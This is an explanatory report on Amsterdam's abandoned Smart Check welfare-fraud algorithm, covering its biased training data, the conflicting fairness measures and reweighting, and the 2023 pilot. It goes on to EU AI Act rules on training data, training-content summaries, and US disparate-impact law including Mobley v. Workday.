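The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the Dutch national government had already used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

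In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a system to take over the first screening of welfare applications. The city's caseworkers do this screening by reading each application and sending suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must pay it back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and save €2.4 million a year.

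No one could lose their benefits because of a Smart Check flag alone. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the government's public entry for the system, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would decide.

### What the model learned from

The most detailed account of the model is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by investigative journalists who tested it with the city's cooperation. Smart Check used 15 features, including applicants' assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

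The training dataset consisted of about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation worthy" or not. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, which made label bias possible.

The dataset also omitted people whom nobody had investigated. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore learned to distinguish between people who had already attracted suspicion, but the city wanted to use it on everyone who applied.

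### The first model

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts then re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center reports that it was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

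The table compares applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The first four rows come from Lighthouse Reports, and the last two are calculated from them.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Truly worth investigating | 59.7% | 47.0% |
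| Share of true cases that the model caught | 59.2% | 44.4% |

The model flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants. But among the people flagged, Dutch applicants were more likely to have been flagged wrongly. The model would therefore appear biased against non-Dutch people if judged by its false positive rate alone, and against Dutch people if judged by its false discovery rate alone.

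The city chose to equalise the figure in the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and considered the false discovery rate a measure of efficiency rather than of harm to vulnerable groups.

That choice has a weakness. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants were in the clear, so wrongly flagging the same share of each whole group affects a larger proportion of the non-Dutch applicants who were. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of each whole group, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

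### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the measures are tied together by arithmetic. In this report's terms,

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR.

Here *p* is the true rate in the group, FPR is the false positive rate, FDR is the false discovery rate, and TPR is the share of true cases that the model catches. For non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam, this gives 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.592, or about 44%.

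Suppose the model had a false discovery rate of 35% for both groups and caught half the true cases in each. The formula then gives false positive rates of about 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 24% for Dutch ones, because *p* differs. To equalise those rates as well, the model would have to catch a smaller share of the true cases among non-Dutch applicants. No choice of weights or thresholds can make all three measures equal across the groups while *p* differs, unless the model makes no false accusations.

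Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, the risk assessment tool behind the dataset described earlier. ProPublica had called the tool biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. Because these rates differ, a tool that is equally reliable for both groups can't also have equal error rates.

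The formula allows a model to reduce bias on several measures at once, although Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing it on one measure will always increase it on another. For example, a hypothetical better model for Amsterdam could catch 80% of true cases in both groups, with false positive rates of 20% for non-Dutch applicants and 15% for Dutch ones. Because it makes fewer mistakes than the first model, the gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 points to 5, the gap in false discovery rates from 6 points to 3, and the gap in the share of people flagged from 18 points to 10. The trade-off becomes hard to avoid when a developer can't improve the predictions and can only move errors from one group to another.

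The value of *p* also depends on the labels, so part of the difference between 59.7% and 47.0% may reflect investigators' judgement rather than applicants' behaviour. Both figures are far above the 7% of people that caseworkers flagged, so these cases were probably not typical of all applicants.

### The reweighted model

The team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check unless they could correct the bias. They reweighted the training data by nationality, in the direction the standard formula gives when one group has more than its share of unfavourable labels:

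- Among cases labelled worth investigating, Western applicants gained weight and non-Western applicants lost it.
- Among cases labelled not worth investigating, non-Western applicants gained weight and Western applicants lost it.

This worked on the measure the city had chosen, as the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny, according to the Pulitzer Center.

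The city had not tried to correct the bias against men, and it persisted. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction for nationality widened that gap substantially too. The city hadn't looked for a bias against parents, and Lighthouse Reports found it later.

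Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better at choosing whom to investigate.

### The 2023 pilot

Smart Check screened all new applications from June to August 2023 (dates from Lighthouse Reports), and its flags now had consequences. It scored nearly 1,600 applications.

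The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although it was meant to send fewer. The applications it flagged were hardly any more likely to warrant investigation.

The city gives a more favorable account on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures for these findings, whereas Lighthouse Reports published the counts behind its analysis, so the journalists' account of the performance is more convincing. Neither comparison with caseworkers is ideal, because the model completely replaced their screening during the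 pilot and nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

### What might have gone wrong

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the extra investigations happened because the threshold was too low for a model trained on data in which more than half the cases deserved investigation. By a rough calculation, if half of the training cases but only 7% of real applications deserve investigation, and nothing else differs, an application that scores 0.56 has about a 9% chance of deserving it. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

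The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected, since the team based the weights on people caseworkers had already singled out, and the link between nationality and errors may differ among ordinary applicants. But the gap between men and women also reversed, even though the city never reweighted by sex.

The staff who checked the flags may also have affected the result. A flag counted as wrong only if they found nothing that deserved investigation. If they were quicker to find fault with men and with non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags in those groups would count as wrong, and the model would seem biased against women and Dutch people. But the experts who checked the first model found the opposite pattern, so this explanation fits both results only if the two sets of reviewers judged differently.

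Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a 22% higher rate. A gap at least that large would appear about 16% of the time even if the model treated the sexes equally. If it wrongly flagged 20% of men and 24.4% of women, that probability would be about 3%. The pilot may have been too small to settle the question, which fits the city's description of its bias analysis as inconclusive.

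### How outsiders got to see the data

Much of this is known only because Amsterdam let journalists examine the system. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of AI systems in actual public use are still rare. Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year fighting for similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its own model for bias.

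Amsterdam handed over its code and documentation, but European data protection law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists wrote the tests and sent them to the city, officials ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals. Those totals gave separate confusion matrices by sex, age, nationality and parenthood for three datasets, before and after reweighting.

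This arrangement has limits. The journalists had to trust that the city ran the tests honestly, though they saw no sign that it hadn't. The city could not reproduce its original split of the data for training and testing, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in its own bias report. The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time, so they can't show how the model treated groups such as women with a migration background. Still, remote access revealed the bias against parents that the city had missed, and Lighthouse Reports thinks it could become a template for auditing public algorithms without exposing private records.

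### The decision to stop

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), ended the pilot. The city could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate, and he said later that he would have found such a result very difficult to justify. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

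Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, did not think the results justified abandoning Smart Check and wanted about 12 more months to refine it. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, concluded that it may have been a mistake to start with one of the most complicated systems. He answered "Niente, zero, nada" when the journalists asked about using AI to assess welfare applicants again.

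#### The recipients' council

The people the system would assess had objected from the start. In late 2021, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, the council called for the project to end. It considered some features, such as year of birth, discriminatory, and objected that the city would process everyone's personal data without democratic control to find a small number of problems. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the algorithm was "disproportionate".

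The arithmetic supports part of that objection. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, even a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 10% of the rest will flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones. But the city was looking for errors of all kinds, which are more common than fraud.

In response, the city removed age and some other features, but went ahead. De Koning believes the council would never have approved, because its members feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, told the journalists that a discriminatory system was exactly what the council had warned about.

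#### Critics inside and outside the city

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought reweighting couldn't solve the problem. Even if it removed the bias against migrants as a group, the model might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and each further division would make the bias harder to detect. He also questioned the system's purpose, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

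Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, learned of Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to launch, after years of development. She thinks the city's many protocols obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified, and wonders whether the money could have paid for more staff to deal with people in person.

Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology makes a related criticism of fairness methods in general, in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she argues that these methods can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether it is justified. There are also countless ways to make two groups' numbers equal, many of them unrelated to the reason for wanting equality. Reweighting in Amsterdam is an example, because it brought two figures together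 without anyone establishing why they had differed. Weerts doesn't rule out using algorithms to detect fraud, but suspects that using them properly may cost more than preventing fraud in other ways.

Amnesty International goes further, calling for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and for public bodies to stop using them now (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

### Back to the caseworkers

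The caseworkers who took over again after the city stopped Smart Check were biased too. When the city tested its old process as a benchmark, it found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same pattern that appeared in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, finds this difficult about the decision, since returning to caseworkers also meant choosing a biased system. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, points out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically, and asks why AI should have to meet a higher standard.

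One answer is that the city can question a caseworker and overrule a single decision, while a model applies the same mistake to every application. Critics such as de Zwart would also say that caseworkers' bias is no reason to use a biased model. But Chen is right that the city learned about its caseworkers' bias only because it was testing a model. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), written a month before the pilot ended, the city's executive agreed with its auditors that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

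The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. The problem extends beyond Amsterdam. In October 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) described an internal analysis at UWV, the national benefits agency, which found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had received the analysis in December.

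Amsterdam also planned a more useful test. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Groot Wassink proposed adding random checks to those that staff make because something looks suspicious. If random checks find errors equally often in two groups but staff investigate one group more, staff are suspecting that group unfairly. Random checks would also supply outcomes for people whom nobody had suspected, which the 3,400 old investigations lacked.

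## What the law requires of training data

When Amsterdam assembled the training data for Smart Check, no AI-specific law set a quality standard for them. The EU has since adopted the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and sets requirements for the data behind *high-risk* systems. These include software for screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and assessing claims for public benefits. The Act also covers developers outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

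The requirements for high-risk data do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed and partly rewrote them.

### What Article 10 asks for

Most of the Act's data rules are in Article 10. The table lists the article's main requirements, based on the amended wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, and pairs each with a fault from an earlier section that it might catch.

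| What the developer must do | A fault it might catch |
|---|---|
| Use relevant data that sufficiently represent the people the system will assess | A symptom checker that learns only from smartphone users |
| Make the data as complete and free of errors as possible | Bank records that omit loans repaid to informal lenders |
| State what the data are supposed to measure | Medical spending that stands in for illness |
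| Take account of the setting in which people will use the system | A welfare model that learns only from applicants already under suspicion |
| Look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially if outputs affect later inputs | Patrols that produce the crime records behind the next patrols |
| Take appropriate measures against those biases | Hiring labels that repeat managers' prejudices |

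The list covers wrong labels and feedback loops as well as people missing from the data. The third requirement could be the most useful, but the developer of the health-risk algorithm could have met it by writing that spending represents need. The requirement to look for bias might then have exposed the error, but only if the developer had compared spending with medical records. Article 10 does not prescribe any particular test.

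The law also sets no numbers for how representative the data must be or how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and it doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use. A city in Amsterdam's position would still have to choose between measures that conflict. European standards bodies are supposed to supply more of the technical detail, but their work is late.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

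The AI Act originally gave developers of high-risk systems an exception to the EU's general ban on processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, so that they could look for bias. The Digital Omnibus moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to those that develop or use other AI systems and models. The Omnibus gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits.

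The exception applies only if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must also:

- protect the data with measures such as replacing names with codes
- control and record who has access
- keep the data from other parties
- record why it needed them
- delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

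In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended that such processing continue to be allowed only when strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps that condition.

Some of these safeguards could make audits harder. If no other party may access the data, a developer may be unable to give them to an independent auditor. The arrangement in Amsterdam, where officials ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals, might still be possible. A developer that deletes the data after correcting a bias also can't use them to check the next version of the model.

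Article 10 will require developers of high-risk systems to look for bias. The wider exception in Article 4a permits bias checks but explicitly does not require them of anyone else. Many organisations can therefore still choose not to check, although they have lost a legal excuse for not doing so.

### The new dates

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
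| Article 10 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that are already in use | August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The EU attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up enforcement authorities. It argues that keeping the original date could have raised costs significantly. This is a reasonable concern, since developers might have had to redo their work once the standards appeared. But job applicants and benefit claimants must wait another 16 months for the protection. In the meantime they can rely on the EU's older equality laws, which forbid indirect discrimination but do not tell developers how to prepare data.

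A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its developer may keep selling new copies. If a company launched a CV-screening tool in November 2027 that was trained on managers' old decisions, it could sell that version to private employers indefinitely without meeting Article 10. If it redesigned the tool to remove the bias, the new version might have to comply in full. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and, in some cases, to leave a flawed design alone.

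### The public summary of training data

A separate rule already applies to general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Their developers must publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the European Commission. The rule took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists non-discrimination as one purpose of the summary. A company that builds a product on someone else's model could use the summary to judge how diverse the training data are, then take precautions if necessary.

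The template is poorly suited to that purpose. Developers must list the main datasets, and most must also list the top 10% of scraped website domains by amount of content. They report the size of the data only in very broad ranges and don't have to give the exact mix of sources. The section on processing covers copyright and illegal content. The Commission chose not to require details of how developers curate their data, in order to protect trade secrets. A developer could therefore complete every required field without mentioning a quality filter that discards most text in African American English.

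*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries yet in January 2026 from the largest developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI). It did find four from other developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

The documents were scored against 242 checks, leaving out any that did not apply. Each check was scored 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted by importance. For transparency, the Swiss model Apertus scored 93% and Phi-4 33%. In reply to a question about the use of public data, Microsoft's document stated that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information. Bria, an image model, scored 87%, partly because it uses only licensed data, about which the template requires little information.

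Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. Five days later, the research group behind the scores had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). A later count, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

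Midjourney, Mistral and xAI each scored zero on training data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but all three have since published summaries. Some of the overall increase comes from new models and more thorough searching. Still, the prospect of a fine seems to have led some companies to publish documentation they had not published voluntarily.

Most of the summaries are vague. In August the typical grade was C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The researchers wrote that no developer named the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Most developers mentioned well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without saying which version they used, so outsiders can't check what the data contained. In the later count, the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while one from Pleias, a much smaller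 company, got an A+ for both.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but does not mention bias.

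### Two kinds of discrimination in US law

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 10. People who think a biased model has harmed them have to rely on older discrimination law, which distinguishes two kinds of discrimination.

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The program at St George's did this when it gave women a worse score for being women. *Disparate impact* means using a seemingly neutral rule that excludes one group more than another without sufficient justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma and certain test scores. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the employer had not shown that the requirements were related to the job. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991.

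Bias learned from data usually raises the question of disparate impact, because the developer rarely intends it and the model may never receive the protected attribute. A hiring case has up to three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice disproportionately excludes a group. Under a federal rule of thumb, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of this. In the earlier medical school example, the rates were 30% and 60%, a ratio of one half.
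2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would also meet its needs.

The second step allows performance as a defence, so an employer could repeat the mistake in Franglen's test at St George's and defend its model by citing how accurately it predicts managers' old ratings. The third step limits that defence. To use this step, an applicant would need evidence like that from the four public programmes described earlier, where fairer selection reduced accuracy by no more than 1 percentage point.

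However, those programmes achieved fairness by setting a separate cut-off for each group. The 1991 law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests, so doing this in hiring could be illegal. Choosing a better label avoids the problem because the same rule still applies to everyone.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows. He argued in the order that fear of lawsuits pushes employers to consider race and balance their workforces by race instead of judging people on individual merit. Later that year, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, moved to close complaints based on disparate impact.

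The ban on separate cut-offs shows that employers do face a dilemma. But critics of the order point out that intent is very hard to prove, and when a model has learned from data to discriminate, there may be no intent to find. A president can't repeal an Act of Congress, so applicants can still bring their own lawsuits.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit of this kind concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports his allegation that employers using Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes of receiving his application. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against him or anyone else.

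In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact to continue. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

On 22 June 2026, she ruled on new claims, as described in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026):

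- Claims under California law can continue, even for people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters.
- A disability claim can continue. It alleges that the software rejects people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history.
- A claim about Asian American applicants cannot continue, because the plaintiffs did not follow the proper procedure for adding it.

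These rulings decide only which claims may proceed. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law.

Workday denies the claims and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. It says its technology uses only applicants' qualifications, not their race, age or disability, and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. Ignoring protected attributes answers a charge of disparate treatment better than one of disparate impact, because proxies such as employment gaps remain. Workday's tests could be stronger evidence against disparate impact, depending on what they measured.

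According to court filings cited by Sellers, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software. That figure suggests how many people the case could affect, but employers' own staff, rather than the AI, may have made many of those decisions.

### City and state rules

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has compared its results by sex and by race or ethnicity within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The city sets no pass mark, and the audit does not have to cover age or disability, two of the grounds in Mobley's lawsuit, or examine the training data.

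Compliance appears to be low. In 2024, researchers led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University reported that only 18 of the 391 employers they checked had posted an audit. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether their tools fall under it, and outsiders can't easily verify those decisions.

Sellers also cites Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass an audit overall and still systematically screen out people from some groups. For example, two employers use the same tool, and each has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The tool accepts 60 from A and 30 from B at the first employer, and the reverse at the second. Each group has 90 acceptances overall, but each employer alone falls well below the four-fifths threshold.

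California requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training datasets, including their sources and whether they contain personal information. Like the EU summary, this description does not have to state which groups the data cover. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, but postponed it in 2025.

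### Whether these duties change the incentive

How much a legal duty weakens the incentive to put performance first depends on what is checked, who checks it and what happens if the result is bad.

| Rule | What someone checks | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk data | Data quality and the developer's search for bias | Usually the developer first, then national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
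| AI Act, training summary | Whether the developer completed the template properly | The AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| US disparate impact in hiring | Whether outcomes differ and the employer can justify them | A court, if someone sues | Mainly back pay and court orders |
| New York City audits | Selection rates by sex and race | An auditor the employer hires | $500 to $1,500 per violation |

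For larger companies, the higher of the two EU limits applies, but a large maximum fine may not deter a company that doubts it will be caught. If a company with a turnover of €2 billion thinks it has a 2% chance of paying the maximum of €60 million, its expected cost is €1.2 million. Ignoring the rule would then be cheaper than spending €3 million on better labels that bring in no extra sales. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which could cost far more than the fine.

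Article 10 should make it harder to launch a system without looking for bias at all. Developers will have to document their search, and under the amended Act, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain that documentation through the national authority. But most developers of hiring and welfare systems will assess themselves, so they can choose the measure of fairness on which their system does best, as long as they can defend that choice to an authority that asks.

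Disparate-impact law starts with outcomes, and it is the only one of these rules that directly addresses whether a fairer alternative would work as well. But enforcing it depends on people knowing that software rejected them and having evidence of how it treated everyone else. Claims Journal reports that there has been little litigation so far over employers' use of these tools, partly because many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI.
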